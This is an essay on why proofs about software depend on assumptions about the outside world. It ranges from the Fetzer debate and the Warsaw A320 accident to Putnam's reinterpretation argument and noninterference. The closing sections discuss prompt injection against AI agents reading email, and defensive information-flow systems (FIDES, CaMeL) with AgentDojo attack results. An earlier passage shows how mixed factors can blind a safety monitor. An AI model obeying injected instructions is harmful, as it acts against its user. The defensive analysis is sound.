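In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the more sweeping claim that one can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause physical events. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility". One of his targets was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

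Ten researchers protested to the magazine that the article it had published was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). They denied that anyone in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and pointed to work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that these too are physical things. He wrote that proofs about abstract objects are conclusive, while conclusions about physical systems always depend on experience. Neither side seems to have disputed this, so much of the quarrel was over what verifiers had claimed. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later made Smith's point in a column for the same magazine, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", as the blogger egdaylight reports.

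The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which reports a good reply to Fetzer by Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith). They argued that if one describes a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining "semantic gap" between a physical AND gate and the mathematical function is too small to matter. In their view, anyone who denies that such a model can be useful must also deny that physics is possible. This seems right about gates, which engineers build to match the function.

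Barwise accepted that models of computers are better than most models in applied mathematics. But he distinguished the correctness of a program from that of the whole computer system, which includes its surroundings and users. A model of the user may need to cover what she believes about the program, what she wants, and whether she can use a mouse quickly. He thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison. Fetzer's worry is therefore a weak objection to the model of the chip but a substantial one to the assumptions about people.

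A reader, Richard Dudley, then pointed out that Barwise had misquoted Hoare by leaving out the words "in any given environment" from a sentence about executing a program. Barwise replied that these words did not settle the matter, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and timing. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is the one they intended. Paulson adds that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in verified code itself. If so, verification removes one large class of failures, and the remaining failures come from outside the proof.

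### What has to be true of the lift

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave engineers a way to write down and check what lies outside the proof. Their method starts by separating the machine to be built from the environment it will work in. In Zave's summary of their framework, the environment is "the only thing" that matters when people state requirements.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch the motor and read the sensors in the shaft. Jackson calls these events shared phenomena because they belong to both the machine and the environment. The car's position is private to the environment, and so is the departure of a passenger who got tired of waiting.

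The method needs three statements:

- *R*, the requirement, is what the customer wants to be true in the environment. Here, the car rises to the floor and stops level with it.
- *S*, the specification, mentions only shared phenomena. The controller sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits for the floor's sensor to come on, and switches the motor off.
- *K*, the domain knowledge, consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson writes *E* for it.)

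The engineers then have to show that

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that *R* follows from *K* and *S* together with no further knowledge of the environment.

For the lift, *K* includes two measurements. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. The controller therefore switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor, which is level enough.

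Suppose a mechanic fits stronger brakes and the car travels only 2 more inches. It stops 6.25 inches below the floor, and someone trips. The sensor is on at that height too, so the controller has sent and received exactly the same signals as before, and *S* is still true even though *R* is now false.

The same reasoning shows in general when a specification is enough without *K*. *S* mentions only shared phenomena, so changing something private to the environment cannot make it false if the shared phenomena stay the same. If some such change makes *R* false, then *S* does not entail *R*. *S* can therefore entail *R* by itself only if the shared phenomena determine *R* in every case that *S* allows. "The motor goes off when the sensor comes on" meets this condition, but "The car stops level with the floor" does not, so *K* has to rule out the lift with the strong brakes. This is the argument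 about the two tablet houses, with *K* as the trusted part. Current proposals to prove AI systems safe also need a *K*.

For some requirements, no true *K* is sufficient. A customer might want the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary buttons don't identify the person pressing them, so no controller program can meet this requirement unless someone changes the lift itself. Prescribing only one strength of methotrexate is a change of that kind.

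The symbols in *K* also need a meaning. Jackson supplies it with designations, which are informal rules for recognising what a formal term refers to. For example, Mother(*x*, *y*) might mean that *x* is the genetic mother of *y*. If the rule used only the word "mother", readers would not know whether to count stepmothers. The rule has to be informal because it connects the formal text to things that are not text. Hilary Putnam's argument about interpretation explains why more formal text could not make that connection. As a warning, Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Nobody had specified exactly what "shut" meant, and Jackson thought this made the mistake easy.

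### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. An A320 slows down using wheel brakes, spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *11.2 Reliability requirements* explains that reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, so a safety feature keeps the reversers locked until the aircraft has landed.

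According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing legs, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, regardless of wheel speed. The spoilers would extend if both shock absorbers were compressed or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, the report therefore does not support the common story that the software took turning wheels as the sign of a landing and the wheels slid over the water without turning.

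Put in Jackson's form, the reasoning behind the reversers was roughly this:

- *R*: once the pilot selects them, the reversers deploy if and only if the aircraft has landed.
- *S*: once the pilot selects them, the reversers deploy if and only if both legs signal compression.
- *K*: both legs signal compression if and only if the aircraft has landed.

*R* follows from *K* and *S* in one step. The braking software worked as specified, according to the textbook, but *K* was false that afternoon. The crew had added speed because of warnings about sudden wind changes, and they banked the aircraft right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still producing a lot of lift, and the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The reversers and spoilers unlocked only then, with 1,275 metres left. The aircraft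 ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The commission concluded that the tyres aquaplaned on the wet runway at various stages, probably from the beginning, which made braking much less effective. Aquaplaning may also have kept the wheels from spinning fast enough to release the spoilers early, although the left wheels were not pressing firmly on the runway anyway. The commission's account of the wheel brakes is inconsistent. In one passage the brakes depend on the wheels reaching 72 knots, and in another they depend on a different speed that the brake computer calculates.

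The commission blamed the accident mainly on the crew, who continued the landing with a tailwind well over the limit when they could still have gone around for another attempt. It named the design of the braking system and a gap in the manual as contributing factors. The pilots could not override the lock, and the commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would let the pilots' knowledge stand in for *K*, but pilots can be mistaken too, as at Warsaw, where the bounce on the right leg gave them the impression that both legs were down.

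A weaker condition, such as compression on either leg, would have released the reversers sooner at Warsaw, but it could also have released them on a landing where one leg touches briefly and the aircraft lifts off again. Part of the trouble is that "landed" is hard to designate when an aircraft has one leg on the runway and much of its weight still on its wings. The engineers had to decide in advance whether that counted.

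### When the statement is the only thing left to check

*K* is mostly unnecessary in pure mathematics, where the subject matter already consists of abstract structures, and Smith made an exception for mathematics for that reason. A compression library comes close to this case, since one natural requirement, that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, concerns only strings. The informal step remains, however, because a program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement without compressing anything.

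In 2026, AI systems write proofs that would have taken people months or years, and the informal step is now much of the work left for people. In a later 2026 talk, also called *Lean*, de Moura describes how Alexeev and Mixon used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof that resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. Lean's kernel can verify that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to judge whether that statement is the problem Erdős posed.

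This can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalise it as the claim that for every number *N* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both above *N*, with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4. This is correct on paper, where squaring makes the order of the primes irrelevant. But in Lean, when *p* and *q* are natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 11 − 101 is 0. Any two different primes above *N* then satisfy the condition if *p* is the smaller. The statement therefore follows in a few lines from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean's kernel would be right to accept the proof, but the theorem it proves is not the twin prime conjecture.

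Contradictory assumptions are another trap. A theorem that begins "for every even prime greater than 2" is true whatever follows, because there are no such primes.

A reviewer therefore has to read the statement, every definition it relies on and any axioms the author has added. Together these are usually much shorter than the proof, so the reviewer can skip the 20,000 lines that worried De Millo and colleagues. The reviewer can also test the statement. Trying it on 11 and 101 exposes the faulty subtraction, and finding one object that satisfies the assumptions shows that they are not contradictory. Another test is to try to derive something that the intended theorem would imply, such as a pair of primes above 1,000 that differ by 2.

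Such tests work well because the reviewer can compute any example on the spot, and a definition doesn't change until someone edits it. To review the *K* of a lift, someone has to go to the shaft and measure how far the car travels after the motor stops, and measure it again whenever a mechanic changes the brakes.

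## Why a formal text does not choose its own interpretation (from 1980)

Jackson's designations had to be informal because they connect a text to things that are not text. In *Models and Reality* (1980), the Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no amount of additional text could replace such connections. On his argument, however many sentences we wrote about people, crates and injuries, things other than people could still fit the word "person". Putnam imagined a finished science that contains every true sentence and agrees with every measurement anyone will make. Even then, he argued, any word that observation does not settle could refer to quite different things.

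### Truth in a model

To interpret a formal text, a logician first picks a domain, the collection of things the text is about. Each name then gets one thing from the domain, each predicate such as "is a person" gets a set of things, and each relation such as "is carrying" gets a set of pairs. "Ben is a person" is true under the interpretation if the thing assigned to "Ben" belongs to the set assigned to "person". "Not" and "and" work as one would expect, and "every" runs through the whole domain. Logicians call an interpretation a model of a text if it makes all the text's sentences true. (A world model, in the engineers' sense, is a description. Here the model is what the description fits.)

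Putnam began with a theorem of Löwenheim and Skolem about first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not". If a text in this logic has an infinite model, it also has a countable one, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. We build it by starting with any object from the original domain. Whenever a statement of the form "there is an *x* such that…" is true of the objects chosen so far, we add one *x* that makes it true. Each round adds only countably many objects, because the language has countably many formulas. After infinitely many rounds, every such statement has its *x* among the chosen objects, so they make the same sentences true as the full domain did.

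This has an odd consequence for set theory. Its axioms imply Cantor's theorem that no list can contain all the real numbers, yet if the axioms are consistent, they have a countable model, and everything that counts as a real number in that model can be listed. This is not a contradiction, because the list is not itself an object in the model, but the axioms evidently do not fix what "uncountable" means. Putnam then added measurements to the argument. Even if we fix the values of countably many physical quantities at countably many places and times, some countable model of the axioms agrees with all of them.

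The argument can be made with simpler tools than the theorem. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that any world with enough things in it can satisfy any consistent theory. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, also prefers elementary versions of the argument. The easiest is the permutation argument, which Putnam presented in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) and which Button traces back to Frege in 1893.

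### Swapping Ben and the crate

Take a warehouse with three things in it. Objects *a* and *b* are people, *c* is a crate, and only the crate is damaged. A text about the warehouse uses "harmed" for injury and damage alike. Now swap *b* and *c* everywhere in the interpretation:

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Ben" | *b* | *c* |
| "Crate 7" | *c* | *b* |
| "is a person" | *a*, *b* | *a*, *c* |
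| "is harmed" | *c* | *b* |
| "is carrying" | (*b*, *c*) | (*c*, *b*) |

"Ben is a person" is still true, because "Ben" now names the crate and the crate is now in the set for "person". "No person is harmed" is also still true, because neither *a* nor *c* is in the set for "harmed", even though the only thing in that set is now a human being.

The same works for any domain and any one-to-one rearrangement π of it. If a name used to refer to *x*, let it refer to π(*x*). If a relation used to hold of (*x*, *y*), let it hold of (π(*x*), π(*y*)), and of no other pairs. Every sentence then keeps its truth value, however long it is. A simple sentence is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "every" do too, because π reaches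 everything in the domain, so checking every π(*x*) amounts to checking everything.

A text can rule out most interpretations of its words and still leave several. Suppose there are three objects, and the text consists of three sentences: there are exactly two persons, exactly one thing is harmed, and no person is harmed. Three objects form 8 possible sets, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to interpret "person" and "harmed". The text rules out 61 of them. The other three are rearrangements of one another, so no further sentence using only these two words can distinguish between them.

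### When a swap is dangerous

A safety monitor that always interpreted every word using the same swap would still work. If Ben were hurt, the crate would fall into the monitor's set for "harmed", and since the monitor also counts the crate as a person, it would sound the alarm. Putnam's later example works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) explains that one can reinterpret "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Similarly, relabelling messages leaves secrecy intact.

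Problems arise when words get their meanings separately. Suppose a reliable damage sensor ensures that "harmed" covers whatever is really hurt or broken, but the monitor still applies "person" to *a* and *c*. Perhaps it learned from photographs in which everyone wore an orange jacket, and today Ben has left his on the crate. If only Ben is hurt, "harmed" covers just *b*, so the monitor reports that no person is harmed. All three sentences of the text are true, just as they were when only the crate was damaged. A proof that the system keeps "no person is harmed" true would therefore hold in both warehouses, much as a proof about tablet numbers holds in both houses.

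### Newman's objection to Russell

Half a century before Putnam, Bertrand Russell argued that people know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman replied that people would then know almost nothing about that world. In Newman's definition, two systems share a structure if one can pair off their members so that related things in one always correspond to related things in the other. For example, a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who are acquainted has the same structure as the group.

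The map also fits a drawer containing as many spoons as the map has dots. If we match each spoon to a different dot, the pairs of spoons whose dots are joined by a line form a relation with the same structure as the map. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

A defender of Russell might insist on real relations instead of arbitrary lists. Newman imagined four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and an arbitrary relation that links *a* to each of the others. The same relation links events whose names come from different alphabets, so it is trivial but not fictitious. The defender could require "important" relations instead, but then importance would have to be one of the basic qualities of the world, which Newman thought absurd. He concluded that one must already know which relation is meant. Readers usually take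 Russell's reply, a letter of 24 April 1928, as a concession, but *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) argues that the printed text has lost a crucial "not".

Newman's objection applies to any specification that requires only that a system's internal records mirror the warehouse under some correspondence, because with enough records such a correspondence always exists.

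### Causes, natural kinds and sensors

The obvious reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say "cat". Button notes that after a rearrangement, the word might refer to a jumble of molecules scattered through space and time, which doesn't cause anyone to say it. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is itself text, and that including it "is just adding more theory". In the warehouse example, we could add an alarm *d*, which the damaged crate set off, and the sentence "whatever set off the alarm is harmed". After the swap, "set off" applies to the pair (*b*, *d*) instead of (*c*, *d*), and the sentence is still true.

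Lewis replied that Putnam had confused a constraint on interpretation with a description of that constraint. The swapped interpretation makes the sentence about the alarm true, but Ben did not set off the alarm. If causes determine what words refer to, "harmed" refers to the crate whether or not any text contains a theory of causes. A sceptic can keep asking what each word of this reply refers to and, under the rules of debate, never lose. Lewis thought this was a fact about debates and that the reply could still be correct.

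According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers side with Lewis, though it lists Button among those who have since defended a more sophisticated form of Putnam's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* records that Putnam himself eventually rejected the whole argument and accepted that even an ideal theory might be false. Lewis's distinction seems right, but it explains reference by appealing to causes outside the text, so it doesn't support the hope that a longer specification would interpret itself. It is also hard to say which causes count, since most people's beliefs about electrons come from textbooks, and "electron" does not refer to textbooks.

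Lewis preferred a different constraint, that words tend to refer to sets whose members belong together by nature rather than to miscellaneous ones. Ann and Ben make a more natural set than Ann and a crate, so "person" refers to Ann and Ben. Naturalness comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural set than metal things, which in turn form a more natural set than green things. Lewis considered the basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, the most natural, and held that ordinary classes such as cats derive a lesser naturalness from them through long chains of definition.

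This constraint works well for the crate, but less well for "harmed". Bodily injury, the loss of anything a person values, and being worse off than before all seem like reasonably natural meanings, and a specification needs to mean one of them. Lewis expected some indeterminacy of this kind to remain. Button doubts that anyone can tell how natural a property is, or that there must be a single best interpretation. The constraint therefore rules out mistakes that no human reader would make, but leaves open most of the questions that people dispute.

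Engineers have a more practical answer, which is to connect some of the symbols to the world. Putnam saw that a program alone would not be enough, because its instructions refer only to what is inside the computer and so cannot settle what its symbols stand for outside. Sensors help a great deal. If they correctly report which objects are people and which are damaged, the only rearrangement still possible in the warehouse swaps Ann and Ben, which leaves "no person is harmed" with its intended meaning. Actuators help too. If a robot lifts the crate and its reading for "Crate 7" changes, it has good evidence that the symbol tracks the crate and not Ben.

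But if a third person is in a locked office that no sensor reaches, the readings leave open whether "harmed" covers that person. Putnam's argument allows for this situation. He showed that even if observation correctly fixes how observational words apply to everything people can observe, the interpretation of the other words can still vary, and so can that of observational words applied to unobservable things. A sensor also ties a symbol to whatever triggers it, which may not be what the operators have in mind, as with the valve indicator at Three Mile Island.

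Specifications are still useful. Excluding 61 of 64 interpretations is progress, and people who already speak a language rarely take the word for a colleague to mean a crate. Putnam concluded in 1980 that "We interpret our languages or nothing does". One can reject the philosophy behind that remark and still accept that anyone who relies on a specification also relies on its readers, its sensors or some other link to the world, and that this link is therefore "trusted" in the engineers' sense.

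### Hidden factors in data

A similar problem arises in machine learning, with hidden factors instead of words. A photograph of the warehouse, for example, depends on where people are standing and how bright the light is. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without further assumptions, a program cannot in general discover such factors from unlabelled photographs and give each its own internal variable. Many researchers had hoped that this was possible.

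A small case shows why. Suppose the data depend on two independent factors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each following a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

The *u*s are also independent and follow the same normal curve, and one can recover the *z*s from them. So for any process that turns the *z*s into photographs, there is another that turns the *u*s into the same photographs with the same probabilities. Even a billion photographs could not show which process produced them. For two or more independent continuous factors, the theorem shows that there are infinitely many alternatives in which every new variable mixes all the old ones.

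Mixing can hide what a monitor is meant to detect. Suppose *z*₁ measures injuries to people, *z*₂ measures damage to goods, and the monitor limits *u*₁. On a day when injuries are three standard deviations above average and damage is three below, *u*₁ is 0, so the monitor detects nothing unusual.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out those with well-separated factors without using labels. Extra assumptions can help. If the data are weighted sums of independent factors, and at most one factor is normally distributed, a classical result shows that the factors can be recovered up to their order and scale, though someone still has to identify which factor represents injury.

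### Matching two models without a dictionary

Newman recognised that structure identifies much more when the relation is known in advance. He described a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and nobody else is acquainted. If one can observe who knows whom, only 8 of the 24 ways of assigning the four names fit the description. With as few as six people, some irregular networks fit in only one way, so a map without any names would identify everyone.

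Language models seem to produce this helpful kind of irregular structure. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives passages with similar meanings similar embeddings. Two models usually give the same passage quite different embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to translate between two models without any examples of a passage paired with both of its embeddings. It trains an adapter for each model and a shared translator, which together map both models' embeddings into a common space where the two embeddings of a passage nearly coincide.

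When vec2vec translated embeddings from one model, Granite, into those of two others, the closest match was the right passage 99% of the time for GTR and 95% for GTE. Without translation, the closest match was essentially never right, and the correct passage ranked about 4,100th on average. A translation can be very similar to the correct embedding and still fail to identify the right passage. Optimal transport, a standard method for matching two clouds of points, did little better than no translation at finding the passage, yet its translations into GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 for vec2vec.

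Guy Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) criticised the original training procedure for being unstable and needing a lot of computation, and matched its results with a simple linear map. If anything, this strengthens the evidence that the models share a geometry, since such a simple map would not work otherwise. However, vec2vec translates one model's embeddings into another's, and both models learned from human writing. If that writing gives the wrong strength for a tablet, the two models' embeddings can correspond perfectly and both reflect the error.

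### When two modellers must agree

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one modeller's hidden variable must be a function of another's. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but Alice explains them with a hidden variable *A* and Bob with a different one, *B*. If *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂ once *A* is known, and Bob can work out *B* from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, then *B* is a function of *A*.

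In the exact case, the two sets of observations are independent once the value of *A* is fixed, so the value of *B* computed from *X*₁ is independent of the value computed from *X*₂. But these are the same value, and a quantity that is independent of itself must be constant, so *B* is constant for any fixed value of *A*. If both variables meet both conditions, each is a function of the other, and Alice and Bob can translate between them without loss.

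The bias of a bent coin nearly meets both conditions. In 2,000 flips, someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second thousand from the first, and either thousand is usually enough to estimate the bias to within about 3 percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell proved versions of the theorem that tolerate such small errors. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. The theorem does not cover the 45-degree mixture of factors when each factor affects only one part of the data, because nobody can then work out the mixture from each of two separate parts.

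If a pharmacy prints its box labels from its records, the strength on the label will match the strength in the records whatever the tablets contain. Tablet strength looks like a good candidate for a natural latent because it can be read from either source, but the variable that Alice and Bob are bound to share is the strength in the records. Someone has to test a tablet to find out whether the tablets actually have that strength.

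## Rules about where information may flow (from 1982)

Encryption avoids questions of interpretation because it hides every function of a message at once. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a similarly general rule for shared computers, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. The rule does not depend on what anyone's files are about.

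In their model, a computer is always in some state, each command moves it to another state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Let see(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after *w*, and let *w*′ be the sequence left after deleting every command by members of a group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if

see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, *w*′) for every *w*.

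### A leak on a clinic computer

Suppose a doctor and a receptionist share a computer whose disk has room for ten records. The doctor's only command adds a confidential note, and the receptionist's only command adds a booking. The receptionist's screen shows the bookings and the number of free places on the disk. The clinic wants the doctor not to interfere with the receptionist.

The doctor adds a note, the receptionist adds a booking, and the doctor adds another note. The receptionist's screen now shows one booking and seven free places. Without the doctor's commands, it would show nine free places instead of seven, so the computer violates the rule. The receptionist can work out that the doctor wrote two notes, even without being able to open them.

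The clinic can fix this by reserving five places for each user and showing the receptionist only the free places among her own five. The screen then shows four free places with or without the doctor's commands. In any sequence of commands, removing the doctor's leaves the screen unchanged, because they never change the number of bookings and the screen depends on nothing else.

Goguen and Meseguer noted that users can presumably learn things outside the system, but did not try to describe how. For example, a receptionist could still count the patients who leave the doctor's room. They divided the work into four stages: finding out what security a community needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the statement. They wrote that only the last stage is "purely mathematical". They rejected the view, which they attributed to De Millo, Lipton and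 Perlis, that a social process could replace the proof. But they also thought that what ultimately matters is whether a system's users are satisfied that it is secure enough for their purposes.

### Why one run is not enough

Nobody can tell from a single run whether the clinic computer leaks, because that depends on what the screen would have shown if the doctor had acted differently. If it would have shown seven free places whatever the doctor did, someone reading the screen learns nothing about the doctor's actions.

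*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a theory around this difference. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, which each run satisfies or violates on its own. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, a property of the whole set of a system's possible runs. It requires that for every run, there is another run without the secret commands in which the public user sees the same things.

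The difference matters to programmers, who often start with a loose specification and narrow it down. Narrowing can't break a trace property, because if every run is acceptable, so is every run in a smaller set. But narrowing can break a hyperproperty. In an example by Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that the original allowed, but it reveals the secret. Robustness also requires comparing runs, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics and checking methods for such requirements.

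Hyperproperties can express more than trace properties, but they describe no more of the world outside the computer. If a run is a record of bits, the assistant has the same set of runs in both tablet houses and therefore satisfies the same hyperproperties.

### What a PIN checker gives away

Noninterference is often too strict. A cash machine has to reveal whether a PIN is correct, which violates noninterference. If a customer sets the PIN to 4071, someone who types 4071 sees "correct", but would see "wrong" if the customer's command were deleted. Useful systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate exception that lets some secret information out. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for such exceptions by attaching conditions to their rules. They thought this was safer than exempting a whole program from the policy and trusting it.

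One can calculate how much the cash machine releases. Suppose the PIN is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 four-digit numbers, so that one guess is right with probability *p* = 1/10,000. The answer then reveals, on average,

*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) ≈ 0.0013 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0015 bits

of the PIN's 13.3 bits. A correct guess reveals all 13.3, but almost every guess is wrong and rules out only one number.

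A release as small as 0.0015 bits can still be unacceptable. Suppose a clinic computer told anyone who asked whether a named patient had a disease that affects one person in 10,000. "Yes" is as likely as it was at the cash machine, so the answer also carries 0.0015 bits on average. Most people would accept the cash machine and object to the clinic computer. Because the amount of information is the same in both cases, someone has to judge what the answer is about and who ought to have it.

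The figure also depends on how people choose their PINs, even if the program in the cash machine stays the same. If one customer in ten picked 1234, a thief who tried that number first would succeed 10% of the time, and the machine's answer would reveal about 0.47 bits.

### Contextual integrity

With her theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum tries to explain which releases of information are acceptable. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where a flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context. For example, tenants expect to show a landlord their finances, but people don't usually ask a colleague about her salary. A full norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions on passing it on. The context,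 such as health care or education, supplies the roles these parties can have and the types of information.

The conditions are easy to overlook. Defenders of street cameras argue that anyone passing by could have seen the same people. Nissenbaum replies that people in the street can see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera.

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) puts part of the theory into temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The resulting language can express many of the privacy notions in American laws on health records, children's data and banking. Standard algorithms can then answer several questions about whether an organisation complies.

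A norm in this style might be: "Always, if a doctor sends someone a diagnosis of a patient, the recipient is that patient or is treating that patient." A program can enforce this once it has labels for who is a doctor, who is treating whom, and which messages contain a diagnosis. The program takes those labels as given. If the clinic labels "Your chemotherapy is on Tuesday" as an appointment, the program will let a receptionist read it, and she will learn that the patient probably has cancer. Goguen and Meseguer had explicitly set aside this problem of inferring forbidden information from permitted information.

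Some data have no obvious label. Nissenbaum worries most about mouse clicks, motion-sensor readings and bare GPS coordinates, which seem meaningless by themselves and so fall under no norm, although companies can infer a great deal from them. Labels and norms also go out of date. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) describes a mismatch between programmable privacy rules and users' shifting expectations, and proposes translating those expectations into rules that a computer can enforce.

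### Labels for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or pay bills. It may mistake instructions in an email for instructions from its user. Developers can train models to ignore such text, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Since 2025, several groups have applied flow rules instead, with more attention to integrity. A confidentiality rule limits who can learn from a piece of data, and an integrity rule limits what the data can influence.

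*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives data two labels. The first is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. The second is the set of people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. Before the agent does anything consequential, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy and blocks the action if they violate it, whether or not the model has been fooled.

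A simple version of this scheme would severely limit the agent, because once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it produces is untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, summarise the variable's contents. The summary goes into another variable, and the planning model sends it without reading it. The recipient is trusted because it comes from the user's request, while the message is untrusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted message.

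Sometimes the planning model has to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the email influences the plan by at most one bit. Costa and colleagues consider a single bit unlikely to carry an attack. As with the PIN, that judgement depends on what the bit is used for, since a false "yes" could still put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

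CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, goes further. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at each tool call. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add steps.

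Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Under one rule, neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from untrusted text. Another requires a trusted recipient for direct messages, so an agent that looks up Bob's address in a chat channel may not message him at that address, even if it is correct.

Integrity rules and reader labels both guarantee less than full noninterference, which Costa and colleagues found too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading anything secret. Their guarantee covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, an agent that books a cancer specialist only when a test is positive reveals the result through the booking, even if it copies nothing from the test.

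### What the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

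Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark scored wrongly or that their policies allowed. In the remaining cases, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against either agent with checks. Hiding text in variables recovered more than half of the loss in office tasks, but only about a quarter in banking and less than two fifths in messaging. It made results worse in travel tasks, where the policy already allowed most of the necessary actions and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly.

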